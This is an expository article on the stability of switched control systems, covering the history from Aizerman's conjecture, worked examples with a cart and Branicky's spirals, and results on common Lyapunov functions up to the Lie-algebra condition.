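# Instability of switched systems built from individually stable controllers

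## Feedback, stability and switching: the concepts

In control engineering, a switched system is one whose law of motion changes abruptly from time to time, usually because one controller takes over from another. A well-known problem with such systems is that two controllers can each bring a machine to rest when working alone, yet drive it further and further from rest when control alternates between them. This section uses one small machine to illustrate the few ideas from control theory needed to understand how that can happen and what prevents it.

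### A cart and two controllers

Suppose a one-kilogram cart runs on a straight rail, a motor can push it either way, and the cart must stay at a marked point. Its distance q from the mark and its velocity v make up its *state*, x = (q, v), which is all one needs to know about the present to predict the motion under a given force. The cart and its motor are the *plant*. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements of the state into a motor force. In their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) describe the controller's work as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. Since the force changes the state and the state determines the force, one has to analyze plant and controller together, as a single system called the *closed loop*.

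A simple controller imitates a spring and a damper. It applies the force −sq − dv, where s sets the stiffness of the spring and d the strength of the damping. Writing a prime for a rate of change, the closed loop obeys q' = v and v' = −sq − dv, or in matrix form

x' = Ax, with A = [0 1; −s −d],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Take a soft controller with s = 1 and d = 1, and a stiff one with s = 25 and d = 2. If a computer updates the force at fixed ticks, the natural description is a step-by-step one, x(k+1) = Ax(k), with k counting the ticks and a different matrix A.

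A motionless cart at the mark stays there, so the state (0, 0) is an equilibrium. It is *stable* (strictly, asymptotically stable) if small disturbances stay small and the state returns to it. For linear systems, the eigenvalues of A determine stability. An eigenvalue is a number λ, possibly complex, for which some nonzero vector x satisfies Ax = λx. Along such a vector the motion grows or shrinks like e^(λt), so x' = Ax is stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Engineers call a matrix with this property Hurwitz. In the step-by-step form, each tick multiplies such a vector by λ, so the system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1.

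The soft controller gives the eigenvalues −0.5 ± 0.87i and the stiff one −1 ± 4.9i. Both controllers pass the stability test because the real parts are negative, and in the long run the stiff one damps the motion twice as fast. Real plants are rarely linear, but Åström and Murray show that if the linear approximation at an equilibrium passes the test, the nonlinear system is stable there, at least for small disturbances.

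### Growth before decay

The eigenvalue test describes only long-run behavior. When the cart starts from rest one meter from the mark with the stiff controller on, the strong spring accelerates it to about 3.8 meters per second within 0.3 seconds. The size of the state, measured as √(q² + v²), grows from 1 to about 3.8 before it starts to decay. The soft controller produces no such growth from any starting state.

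The difference lies in the eigenvectors. *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023), a paper on fluid flows, explains that a stable system may not decay steadily if its eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. The largest eigenvalue of the average of A and its transpose, called the numerical abscissa, is the fastest relative rate at which the size of the state can grow. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) notes that if this number is positive, the system can show short-term growth even though its equilibrium is stable. The number is 0 for the soft controller and about 11 for the stiff one.

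The same thing happens in discrete time. The matrix [0.8 2; 0 0.5] is stable because its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.5, but it takes the state (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) and then to (2.6, 0.25) before the state starts to shrink. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes the mechanism as one stable coordinate feeding into another before both decay.

The amount of growth depends on how we measure the size of the state, because √(q² + v²) mixes meters with meters per second. Measuring speed in units of five meters per second eliminates the growth under the stiff controller, but the state can then grow under the soft one. Each controller has a measure of size under which the state never grows, and here the two measures differ. Much of the theory of switched systems deals with this mismatch.

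### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* for a given system is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion of the system. The usual example is energy, which decreases because of friction. Liberzon (2023) points out in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* that the method is attractive because one can compute the rate of change of V without solving the equations of motion. One can then show that the system is stable by checking that the single number V always decreases, instead of following the whole state.

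For a linear system there is a recipe. Try V(x) = x'Px, where P is a symmetric matrix and a prime on a vector or matrix inside such a product denotes its transpose. The rate of change of V is then x'(A'P + PA)x. To make this negative, pick a positive definite matrix Q (one for which x'Qx > 0 unless x = 0) and solve the *Lyapunov equation*

A'P + PA = −Q.

Whenever A is Hurwitz, the equation has a solution P, and P is itself positive definite.

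Take the soft controller, A = [0 1; −1 −1], and let Q be the identity matrix. With P = [a b; b c], multiplying out gives three ordinary equations:

- −2b = −1
- a − b − c = 0
- 2b − 2c = −1

Hence b = 0.5, c = 1 and a = 1.5, so V = 1.5q² + qv + v², and its rate of change is −(q² + v²). V therefore falls at every state except the equilibrium. This improves on the energy of the imitation spring and the cart, which stops falling for an instant each time the cart halts to turn around.

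A *sublevel set* of V consists of all states at which V is at most some number c. For this V it is a filled ellipse around the equilibrium. A motion that starts inside cannot leave, because leaving would require V to rise above c, and V only falls. Engineers call this property *invariance*, and it is useful wherever a machine has limits. Suppose the rail ends one meter on either side of the mark. The smallest value of V at q = 1 or q = −1 is 1.25, so the cart never reaches the end stops if it starts with V below 1.25. For example, it can start at q = 0.5 with v = 0.5, where V is 0.875.

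The test rejects some safe starts. Starting at q = 0.9 with v = 0.3 gives V = 1.575, which fails the test, although the cart would turn back at 0.94 meters. Åström and Murray warn that such estimates can be very conservative and that they depend on the choice of Lyapunov function.

All of this holds only while the soft controller is active. At q = 0.5 and v = −0.5, well inside the ellipse, V falls at a rate of 0.5 under the soft controller but rises at a rate of 5.25 under the stiff one.

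### Switched systems and switching signals

Each closed loop, meaning the plant under one particular controller, is a *mode*. A *switching signal* σ is a function of time that specifies which mode is active. A *switched system* is a family of modes together with such a signal, and for linear modes it reads

x' = A_σ(t) x,

or x(k+1) = A_σ(k) x(k) in discrete time. Liberzon adds the condition that the signal switches only finitely often in any bounded stretch of time, which spares the theory some awkward cases. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, a survey of the field, offer a car with a manual gearbox as an everyday example. Each gear has its own law for how the car answers the throttle, and the driver supplies the signal.

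The state is continuous across a switch, so the cart keeps its position and velocity, and only the law governing its motion changes. If mode 1 runs for time t₁ and mode 2 then runs for time t₂, the state ends at e^(A₂t₂) e^(A₁t₁) x(0), where the matrix exponential e^(At) carries a state forward by time t. Each further switch adds a factor on the left. If a mode is stable, its factor becomes small when the mode runs long enough. But if every switch comes during the growing phase, the growth can compound, and examining each factor separately would not reveal this.

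Switching can depend on time, as with a fixed timetable, or on the state, as with a rule that hands the cart to the soft controller whenever it comes within ten centimeters of the mark. The lecture slides for TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* also allow signals that depend on both time and state, and signals with memory. A thermostat usually has memory because it turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one, so between the two its setting depends on what it did last. When switching depends on the state, the signal is not fixed in advance, because it depends on the motion and changes with the starting point. But from any one starting point the rule produces a particular function of time, so a proof that covers all switching signals also covers every such rule, as long as the rule does not switch infinitely often in a finite time.

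*Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) divides the field by whether the analysis must cover all switching signals. Under *arbitrary switching*, one looks for conditions on the modes that make every signal safe. Under *restricted* (or constrained) *switching*, one takes the modes as given and asks which signals are safe, for instance those that wait a minimum time between switches. Liberzon concedes that the restricted question may seem more reasonable and practical. He defends the study of arbitrary switching partly because it reveals the mechanisms of instability that a restriction has to block, and partly because the mathematics is elegant. Engineers may also need to consider arbitrary switching because they often don't know the signal when they have to finish the design.

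A switched system can be stable under arbitrary switching only if every mode is stable by itself, because arbitrary switching includes signals that never switch. As described at the outset, this condition is not sufficient.

### Uniform exponential stability

The standard requirement under arbitrary switching is *uniform exponential stability*. Shorten and colleagues define it by two constants, M ≥ 1 and β > 0, such that every solution satisfies

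‖x(t)‖ ≤ M e^(−βt) ‖x(0)‖ for all t ≥ 0,

where ‖x‖ is the size of the state. β is a rate of decay that every motion must at least match. M leaves room for growth before the decay: for any family that includes the stiff controller it must be at least 3.8, if one measures size as √(q² + v²). "Uniform" means that the same M and β serve for every switching signal, however fast or badly timed.

A Lyapunov function V gives both constants. For the soft controller alone, V lies between 0.69 and 1.81 times ‖x‖², where the two factors are the eigenvalues of P. V falls at the rate ‖x‖², which is at least 0.55V, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.55t). Taking square roots gives the bound with M = 1.62 and β = 0.28. The true decay rate, given by the eigenvalues of the system matrix, is 0.5, so this method avoids solving the equations but guarantees a slower decay. If one V fell in every mode, the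 same calculation would give a single bound for every switching signal.

For linear modes, this definition is equivalent to one that sounds weaker. Liberzon recounts that David Angeli showed around 1999 that if each signal, taken separately, brings every state to zero, then common constants M and β must exist. When only some signals are allowed, uniform asymptotic stability over the allowed class still implies an exponential rate if the class contains each of its signals after an initial stretch is cut off, according to *Converse Lyapunov Results for Switched Systems with Lower and Upper Bounds* (2024). However, stability under every periodic signal does not guarantee stability under all signals, as *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows.

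### A learned policy and its fallback

These definitions have a new use now that engineers combine two very different kinds of controller. One is a *task policy*, typically a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), which performs well but has not been verified. The other is a *fallback controller*, which is slower or clumsier but has been proven to work. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, 2026) combines a fallback that provably reaches the goal and stays there with a network that has no such theoretical guarantee. A decision module chooses between them while the machine runs. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture.

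In the terms above, this is a switched system with two modes, and the module's choices are its switching signal. Nobody has shown the task policy's mode to be stable, so stability under arbitrary switching can't be guaranteed, because the module could leave the policy in charge forever. Any stability proof for the pair must therefore assume limits on when the module may switch. Certifying the learned controller first removes this obstacle, but switching between two stabilizing controllers can still cause instability. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), which treats linear plants with unknown dynamics, uses its learned controller only when a condition on the data guarantees that this controller is stabilizing, and otherwise uses a fallback controller. One still has to prove that switching between the two does not destabilize the system.

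## 1940s to 1980s: stable modes that diverge when switched

Engineers encountered the danger of switching between stable modes before they had a theory of switched systems. They were studying a single feedback loop whose gain, the strength of its corrective action, changes over time. Such a loop can become unstable when its gain varies within a range, even if it is stable at every constant gain in that range, though it was natural to guess otherwise. For the same reason, switching between two controllers that are each stable on their own can make a machine's state grow without bound.

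### The Lur'e problem and Aizerman's conjecture

*The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) traces the question to I. A. Vyshnegradsky's work on steam engines. In 1877 he modeled an engine with a Watt governor, which regulates its speed. He left out dry friction to make the model linear, worked out when it was stable, and conjectured that under the same conditions the real engine would settle from any starting state. A. A. Andronov and A. G. Maier later proved the conjecture.

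In 1944 A. I. Lurie (many papers spell his name Lur'e) and V. N. Postnikov studied a more general loop of the form

x' = Ax + bφ(y), y = c'x,

where A, b and c are constant. The number y is a measured signal and φ is a nonlinear response to it, such as that of a valve that opens less and less as the signal grows. At any nonzero y, the loop has the gain φ(y)/y. If the graph of φ lies between two straight lines through the origin, the gain always lies between their slopes, and engineers say that φ belongs to that *sector*. If the response were exactly proportional, φ(y) = ky, the loop would be linear with the matrix A + kbc', and its eigenvalues would settle the matter.

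Suppose that A + kbc' is stable for every constant k in the sector. M. A. Aizerman asked in 1949 whether the loop must then be stable from every starting state, for every φ in the sector. The argument for yes is that at each instant the nonlinear system has exactly the velocity that one of the stable linear systems would have at the same state.

But in 1952 N. N. Krasovsky published a counterexample with only two state variables, in which some solutions go to infinity. R. E. Kalman proposed a more cautious version in 1957, in which the slope of φ must stay within the range of stable gains as well. That version fails too. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, there are counterexamples in models of flutter suppression (flutter is a self-sustaining vibration) and of the Watt governor with a servo motor. The motion in these examples settles into a periodic or chaotic oscillation instead of escaping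 to infinity. No motion that starts close to an equilibrium leads to such an oscillation, so an engineer who simulates only small disturbances will miss it.

Stability at each fixed gain does not guarantee stability when the gain varies. The state of a stable linear system can grow before it decays, and changes in the gain may prevent the decay from ever beginning.

### From a varying gain to a switching signal

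In Aizerman's question the gain depends only on y. A harder version lets φ depend on time as well, so that the gain can take any value between 0 and some limit k at any moment. The *absolute stability problem* is to find the critical limit k* at which stability is lost. Margaliot and Yfoulis (2005), in *A Numerical Algorithm for Solving the Absolute Stability Problem in R3*, explain how this becomes a question about switching. The loop obeys x' = (A + a(t)bc')x, with a(t) somewhere between 0 and k, and it is stable for all such gains exactly when the switched system with just the two modes

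x' = Ax and x' = (A + kbc')x

is stable under arbitrary switching.

The two extreme gains are enough because rapid switching between them approximates the gains in between. If the gain is 0 for half of every millisecond and k for the other half, the state moves almost as it would at a steady gain of k/2. More precisely, Shorten and colleagues state in their survey that switching between the extremes can bring the state as close as one likes to any point that the intermediate gains can reach. They also note that the Russian literature often uses "absolute stability" to mean uniform exponential stability under arbitrary switching.

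One of the examples of Margaliot and Yfoulis shows how badly constant gains can mislead. Written as a single equation for a variable z, it is

z''' + 1.5z'' + 3z' + 2z = −k(z' + z).

For constant k, the eigenvalues are the roots of λ³ + 1.5λ² + (3 + k)λ + (2 + k). The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the coefficients of a polynomial, requires 1.5(3 + k) > 2 + k for stability. This holds for every k ≥ 0, so no constant gain in that range destabilizes the loop, however large. If the gain can vary between 0 and an upper limit, the critical value of that limit is only about 3.83. With the gain at 0 for 0.874 seconds and then at 3.83 for 0.696 seconds, a suitably chosen starting state x becomes −x. Repeating the schedule returns it to x, so the motion continues forever without decaying. With any higher limit, some schedule makes the state diverge.

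The circle criterion, a classical test, guarantees stability for this loop only up to a gain of 2.27, well below the critical limit. In a second example, the system is stable for constant gains up to 2.5, by the Routh–Hurwitz test, but for varying gains only up to about 1.74.

### Two spirals in the plane

Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*, popularized a planar example that one can work out by hand. It has the two modes

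A₁ = [−1 10; −100 −1] and A₂ = [−1 100; −10 −1].

Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i, so each mode alone is stable. In either mode, the state spirals clockwise into the equilibrium. Each turn takes about 0.2 seconds and brings the state 18 percent closer.

The spirals have different shapes. Without the −1 entries on the diagonal, mode 1 would move the state around an ellipse on which 10x₁² + x₂² is constant. This ellipse is √10, or about 3.2, times as tall as it is wide. Mode 2 would keep x₁² + 10x₂² constant, which gives the same ellipse on its side. The −1 entries shrink both ellipses by a factor of e^(−t) without changing their proportions.

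Suppose mode 2 is active in the first and third quadrants of the plane and mode 1 in the second and fourth. The state starts at (0, 1), on the vertical axis. Mode 2 carries it through the first quadrant to the horizontal axis, from the short axis of the mode's ellipse to the long one, which multiplies its distance from the origin by √10. The quarter turn takes 0.0497 seconds, during which the decay multiplies the distance by e^(−0.0497), or about 0.95, so the net growth is a factor of about 3.0. Mode 1 then takes over with the state on the short axis of mode 1's ellipse, so the next quarter turn multiplies the distance by about 3.0 again. A full turn multiplies it by about 82, and after one second the state is roughly four billion times as far from the origin as when it started.

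If the two modes exchange quadrants, every quarter turn takes the state from a long axis to a short one. The distance then falls by a factor of about 122 per turn, far faster than in either mode alone. The two rules use the same modes and switch equally often, so the difference comes entirely from where the switches occur.

Switching by a clock, regardless of the state, can also cause divergence. If the mode changes every 0.0497 seconds, beginning with mode 2, each pair of intervals multiplies x₂ by −9.05 and x₁ by −0.09. The state then diverges from every starting point except those with x₂ = 0. If the clock runs at half that speed, each mode turns the state through exactly half a turn before the switch, which brings it back to the same axis of the ellipse. Only the shrinking remains, so the system is stable.

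### Why the growth compounds

Mode 1 has the Lyapunov function V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂², and mode 2 has V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². The table shows the values of both functions over one turn of the diverging motion.

| Time (s) | Mode just active | State | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.050 | 2 | (3.0, 0) | 90.5 | 9.05 |
| 0.099 | 1 | (0, −9.1) | 82 | 820 |
| 0.149 | 2 | (−27.2, 0) | 7,423 | 742 |
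| 0.199 | 1 | (0, 82) | 6,721 | 67,208 |

Each mode's Lyapunov function decreases while that mode is active, as the theory of a single stable system requires. The decrease is about 9 percent, while the other mode's function rises about ninetyfold. The theory allows this rise because it constrains only the active mode's function.

Without switching, mode 2 would carry the state out along its long axis, then bring it back in over the next quarter turn. But the system switches modes when the state is farthest out, so the inward motion never happens and the other mode begins its own outward motion.

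The cart from the previous section also diverges if the stiff controller acts while it approaches the mark and the soft one acts while it moves away. If the cart starts at rest one meter from the mark, it passes the mark at about 3.5 meters per second and, under the soft controller, stops 1.9 meters away on the other side. On a rail without end stops, each further swing is 1.9 times as long as the last.

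At one meter, the imitation soft spring stores 0.5 joules and the stiff one 12.5 joules, so switching from soft to stiff at the outermost point adds 12 joules, which the motor must supply as it pulls the cart in. The switch back to soft happens at the mark, where both springs are relaxed, so it removes no energy. Damping removes energy throughout, but less than the switching adds. With the opposite rule, soft on the way in and stiff on the way out, each swing is less than a twentieth as long as the one before.

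Switching between stable modes can cause instability even when the force does not change suddenly at each switch. In *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems*, Carmona, Freire and colleagues (2005) studied systems whose two modes agree on the boundary between them, so that the velocity of the state never jumps. This agreement is enough to ensure stability in two dimensions, but not in three. For example, a cart with damping 1, stiffness 1 on one side of the mark and stiffness 25 on the other is stable, although the same two modes diverge under a rule that switches on four lines through the equilibrium. In three dimensions, Carmona and colleagues proved that a state can spiral around a cone, following one stable mode on each side of a plane, and come back farther out than it started. Each mode draws the state toward its own plane of slow spiraling, and these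 two planes can lie at very different angles.

### The same effect in two steps

Discrete time gives an even simpler case. Take a plant with two state variables and the law x(k+1) = u, so that the controller simply sets the next state. The plant could hardly be easier to control, because u = 0 brings it to rest in one step. Two engineers instead choose feedback laws u = K₁x and u = K₂x with the gains

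K₁ = [0 3; 0 0] and K₂ = [0 0; 3 0].

The first law takes (a, b) to (3b, 0) and then to (0, 0). The second takes (a, b) to (0, 3a) and then to (0, 0). Either law alone therefore brings every state to zero in two steps. All the eigenvalues of both closed loops are zero, the best possible values under the discrete-time stability test.

When the two laws alternate, starting with K₁ at the state (0, 1), the state moves to (3, 0), then (0, 9), then (27, 0). It triples at every step, so after ten steps it has grown by a factor of 59,049. The first law triples the second coordinate and moves it into the first position, where applying the same law again would erase it. Alternating prevents this, because the second law triples the first coordinate and moves it back to the second position, where the first law triples it again.

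This example also shows that requiring each controller to settle the system very quickly does not guarantee stability under switching. No controller could have better eigenvalues than these two. If the 3 in both gains were replaced by 1,000, each controller would still bring the state to zero in two steps, but alternating between them would multiply the state by 1,000 at every step.

### Systems that are immune

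A system with only one state variable can't diverge in this way, because its stable modes can't move the state away from the origin before bringing it back. If the modes are x' = −x and x' = −5x, |x| shrinks in both, so it shrinks under any switching signal. The same is true in discrete time of x(k+1) = ax when every mode has |a| below 1.

With more variables, modes are safe if they all reduce the same energy x'x, the squared distance from the equilibrium. Its rate of change in the mode x' = Ax is x'(A + A')x, so the condition is that A + A' is negative definite for every mode. Shorten and colleagues list two useful cases:

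- Every stable matrix that is *normal*, meaning AA' = A'A, satisfies the condition. Such a matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to one another.
- A matrix that satisfies the condition still does so after one adds a skew-symmetric matrix S (one with S' = −S), because x'Sx is always zero and S only rotates the state.

For example, the modes [−1 w; −w −1] rotate the state at w radians per second. The distance from the origin falls like e^(−t) regardless of the order of switching or the speeds and directions of rotation. For each of Branicky's modes, the largest eigenvalue of A + A' is 88, so they fail the condition, and the distance can grow at a relative rate of up to 44 per second. Modes that don't share x'x as a Lyapunov function may still share another one, and the next section covers when they do.

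### Weighted averages of the modes

Rapid switching between two modes A₁ and A₂ approximates a weighted average of them, αA₁ + (1−α)A₂, with α between 0 and 1. The switched system can therefore be stable under arbitrary switching only if no such average has an eigenvalue with positive real part.

Shorten, Ó Cairbre and Curran (2000), in *On the Dynamic Instability of a Class of Switching System*, gave a rigorous proof of this condition. Let mode 1 run for a time αT and mode 2 for (1−α)T, and repeat. Over one cycle the state is multiplied by

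e^(A₂(1−α)T) e^(A₁αT) = I + (αA₁ + (1−α)A₂)T + terms of order T²,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that the average has an eigenvalue a with positive real part. Then the matrix for the whole cycle has an eigenvalue close to 1 + aT, and for short enough cycles its absolute value exceeds 1. Repeating the cycle therefore drives some states to infinity.

The modes [−1 4; 0 −1] and [−1 0; 4 −1] fail this test. Each has only the eigenvalue −1, but their average [−1 2; 2 −1] has the eigenvalues 1 and −3. If the system alternates between them fast enough, the state grows almost like e^t.

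The test also shows that a small change to one mode can make a safe pair unstable under switching. Two stable modes with the same pair of real eigenvectors are safe under any switching, because each coordinate along an eigenvector decays independently. Shorten and colleagues tilted the eigenvectors of one mode slightly and kept its eigenvalues the same. They found that, however small the tilt, an average of the two modes becomes unstable if the gap between the fast and slow eigenvalues is large enough. For a tilt of about six degrees, a ratio of 400 between the eigenvalues is enough. An engineer who relies on two controllers having the same eigenvectors therefore needs to know how closely they match.

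A switched system can pass the test and still diverge. Every weighted average of Branicky's two modes has eigenvalues with real part −1. Their equal average is [−1 55; −55 −1], one of the safe rotating modes above, so switching between them very rapidly, with equal time in each, brings the state to rest. The state diverges when the switching is slower and synchronized with the rotation. The cart also passes, since any weighted average of the soft and stiff controllers is another spring and damper.

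As in continuous time, stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for stability under arbitrary switching in discrete time. With the gain of 3, the equal average of K₁ and K₂ has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so a controller that blended the two commands equally would be unstable even without switching. With a gain of 1.5, no average has an eigenvalue above 0.75 in absolute value, but alternating between K₁ and K₂ still multiplies the state by 1.5 at every step.

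### Unstable modes that switching can stabilize

Switching can also stabilize a system whose modes are all unstable. The modes [1 0; 0 −3] and [−3 0; 0 1] are both unstable, since each makes one coordinate grow. If the system alternates between them for equal times, each coordinate grows at rate 1 half the time and shrinks at rate 3 the other half, so the state goes to zero. Shorten and colleagues report more generally that if some weighted average of the modes is stable, a suitable switching rule stabilizes the system, and a quadratic Lyapunov function proves it. For two linear modes, a quadratic Lyapunov function can prove stability under a switching rule only if a stable average exists.

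A stabilizing switching rule may exist even when no weighted average of the modes is stable. Changing the −1 entries in Branicky's two matrices to +1 makes each mode spiral outward, with the distance from the origin growing 22 percent per turn, and makes every weighted average of the matrices unstable. Yet using mode 1 in the first and third quadrants and mode 2 in the other two reduces that distance to about 1.2 percent of its previous value with each full turn.

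## 1986 to 2002: one Lyapunov function for every mode

Switching between Branicky's two modes can cause divergence because each mode's Lyapunov function rises while the other mode is active. If the modes share a *common Lyapunov function*, a single function V that decreases in every mode, no switching signal can make V rise. Most results on stability under arbitrary switching concern when such a function exists and how to find it.

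### Why one function is enough

The calculation that gave a bound for the soft controller alone carries over to any number of modes. Suppose that V lies between a‖x‖² and b‖x‖², and that in every mode it falls at a rate of at least c‖x‖², where a, b and c are positive constants. The state does not jump at a switch, so V doesn't either, and V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−ct/b) V(x(0)) at all times. Taking square roots gives

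‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a) e^(−ct/(2b)) ‖x(0)‖.

None of these constants depends on the switching signal, so this is uniform exponential stability.

For example, suppose the cart alternates between the soft controller and a medium one with stiffness 4 and damping 2. The function V = 2q² + qv + v² works for both. Its rate of change is −q² + qv − v² under the soft controller and −4q² − 6qv − 3v² under the medium one, and both are negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The formula above then gives M = 1.67 and β = 0.10 for every possible schedule. The function found earlier for the soft controller, 1.5q² + qv + v², does not work for the pair because it rises slightly under the medium controller at some states, such as q = 0.6 and v = −0.7.

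Each sublevel set of V is also invariant under both modes, so a cart that starts with V below 1.75 never reaches the end stops one meter from the mark, no matter when the controllers switch.

### The converse theorem

In work published from 1986 to 1989, A. P. Molchanov and Y. S. Pyatnitskiy proved that if a switched system with linear modes is uniformly exponentially stable under arbitrary switching, then its modes have a common Lyapunov function. The method therefore never fails on such a system because no common Lyapunov function exists.

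A short construction shows why. Let β be the guaranteed decay rate, and let V(x) be the least upper bound of e^(βt)‖x(t)‖ over all times t ≥ 0 and all switching signals, for motions that start at x. Stability keeps V(x) between ‖x‖ and M‖x‖. If any mode runs for a time h, every motion available from the new state continues one that was already available from x, so V at the new state is at most e^(−βh)V(x), which means that V decreases in every mode.

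This V measures the size of x, as ‖x‖ does, but its level sets have a different shape. By the converse theorem, a switched linear system is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when a single such V shrinks at a common rate in all its modes.

Shorten and colleagues list the forms that the function can take. One can always choose it to be strictly convex and homogeneous of degree two, meaning that doubling x quadruples V. One can also choose a function made of quadratic pieces, or of linear pieces, whose sublevel sets are polygons or their higher-dimensional counterparts. A smooth choice is a sum of even powers,

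V(x) = (l₁'x)^(2p) + … + (l_N'x)^(2p),

with suitable vectors l₁ to l_N and a suitable whole number p. The list does not include a single quadratic function x'Px, which is the form that engineers find easiest to work with.

The theorem does not show how to find V. Hespanha and Morse point out in *Switching Between Stabilizing Controllers* (2002) that the existing proofs are not constructive. Computing the V defined above would require knowing every motion under every switching signal, and we would then already know whether the system is stable. In practice, engineers choose a restricted form for V and search within it.

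### Searching for a quadratic function

The function V = x'Px is a common quadratic Lyapunov function if P is positive definite and

Ai'P + PAi < 0 for every mode i,

where "< 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. These are *linear matrix inequalities*, so called because the unknown P enters them linearly. If two matrices P satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two, so the set of solutions is convex.

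For the cart one can draw this set. Only the proportions of V matter, so write V = aq² + 2bqv + v². Under a controller with stiffness s and damping d, V decreases exactly when

(a − bd − s)² < 4bs(d − b).

For each controller, the points (b, a) that pass this test fill an ellipse, and a common quadratic function exists if the ellipses overlap. The ellipses of the soft and medium controllers overlap, for instance at b = 0.5 and a = 2, the function used above. The soft controller's ellipse ends at a = 2.62 and the stiff controller's starts at a = 16.8, so they don't overlap. The soft controller needs a V that puts little weight on position, while the stiff one needs a lot.

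The picture also shows why all the modes of a planar system have a common quadratic Lyapunov function if every three of them do. Shorten and colleagues trace this to Helly's theorem, by which finitely many convex sets in the plane share a point if every three of them do.

With n state variables, P has n(n+1)/2 unknown entries. A computer can search for them by starting from a trial P, finding the largest eigenvalue among the matrices Ai'P + PAi, and adjusting P to lower it while keeping P bounded. The largest eigenvalue is a convex function of P, so the search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Once the eigenvalue is below zero, P proves stability, and anyone can check this by substitution. For families with infinitely many modes, Shorten and colleagues describe a method that combines gradient steps with random sampling of the modes. If a common quadratic function exists,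 the method finds one with probability 1.

### Proving that no quadratic function exists

A failed search could mean that the solver stopped too early, so engineers also want a proof that P does not exist. For two modes, the proof consists of two positive semidefinite matrices X₁ and X₂, not both zero, such that

A₁X₁ + X₁A₁' + A₂X₂ + X₂A₂' = 0.

To see why this rules out P, multiply the left side by P and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Rearranging the factors turns the result into

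trace X₁(A₁'P + PA₁) + trace X₂(A₂'P + PA₂).

If P satisfied both inequalities, this sum would be negative, but it is zero. Shorten and colleagues also state the converse, that such matrices exist whenever no P satisfies both inequalities.

For Branicky's modes, [−1 10; −100 −1] and [−1 100; −10 −1], one can take

X₁ = [45 −1; −1 45] and X₂ = [45 1; 1 45].

Then A₁X₁ + X₁A₁' = [−110 −4048; −4048 110], and the corresponding matrix for mode 2 is its negative. The sum is zero, so the modes have no common quadratic Lyapunov function. We already knew this because the switched system can diverge, but the certificate proves it without simulation or knowledge of a bad schedule.

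Shorten and colleagues argue that a numerical solver gives little insight into why a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists or fails to exist, and that it works poorly with a very large number of modes. Researchers in the 1990s therefore spent much of their effort looking for properties of the matrices that guarantee such a function.

### Modes that commute

The simplest such property is that the modes commute, A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. The order of the factors e^(A₁t) and e^(A₂t) then doesn't matter, so one can combine all the time in mode 1 into one factor and all the time in mode 2 into another. Each factor shrinks as the total time in its mode grows.

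K. S. Narendra and J. Balakrishnan gave an explicit common Lyapunov function in 1994. They solved A₁'P₁ + P₁A₁ = −I for P₁, then A₂'P₂ + P₂A₂ = −P₁ for P₂. The matrix P₂ works for mode 2 by construction. It also works for mode 1 if R = A₁'P₂ + P₂A₁ is negative definite. Because the modes commute, a few lines of algebra give A₂'R + RA₂ = I. Thus −R solves a Lyapunov equation for mode 2 and must be positive definite, so R is negative definite.

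Controllers rarely have this property. Two different spring-and-damper controllers on the cart never commute, because the first row of A₁A₂ is the second row of A₂, the first row of A₂A₁ is the second row of A₁, and these rows differ whenever the controllers do.

### Triangular modes

A weaker requirement is that all the modes have upper triangular matrices, with only zeros below the diagonal. The last state variable then evolves independently of the others and decays in every mode. The variable before it would decay on its own, and its only input is the decaying last variable, so it decays too. The same argument applies to each earlier variable, up to the first.

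For the modes [−1 c; 0 −1], with different values of c, the function V = x₁² + kx₂² has rate of change −2x₁² + 2cx₁x₂ − 2kx₂², which is negative if k is larger than c²/4. A large enough k therefore works for all the modes. If c can be as large as 100, k must exceed 2,500. The system is then stable under arbitrary switching, but the bound on the state has M of about 50, which allows a lot of growth before the decay.

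The modes must be triangular in the same coordinates. The matrices [−1 4; 0 −1] and [−1 0; 4 −1], which diverge under fast switching, are both triangular, but the first has its zero below the diagonal and the second has its zero above it.

### The Lie-algebra condition

It can be hard to tell whether coordinates exist in which all the modes are triangular. In *Stability of switched systems* (1999), Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse gave a test that works directly on the original matrices. It uses the *commutator* [A, B] = AB − BA, which measures how far A and B are from commuting. The *Lie algebra* generated by the modes consists of all linear combinations of the modes, their commutators, the commutators of all these matrices, and so on. The algebra is *solvable* if taking all commutators of its elements, then all commutators of the resulting matrices, and so on, eventually leaves only the zero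 matrix. They showed that a switched linear system with stable modes and a solvable Lie algebra has a common quadratic Lyapunov function.

Consider the modes

A₁ = [−3 1; −1 −1] and A₂ = [−4 1; 0 −3].

Their commutator is C = [1 −1; 1 −1]. Since [A₁, C] = 0 and [A₂, C] = C, every commutator in the algebra is a multiple of C. These multiples commute with one another, so taking commutators again gives zero, and the switched system is stable under arbitrary switching.

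The proof reduces the problem to the triangular case. Sophus Lie proved that if the algebra is solvable, some change of coordinates, possibly with complex numbers, makes all the modes upper triangular. Liberzon and colleagues then build a diagonal P one entry at a time, choosing each entry large enough to outweigh the couplings, as with k above. They also show that a nonlinear switched system is stable for small disturbances if the linear approximations of its modes at the equilibrium generate a solvable algebra.

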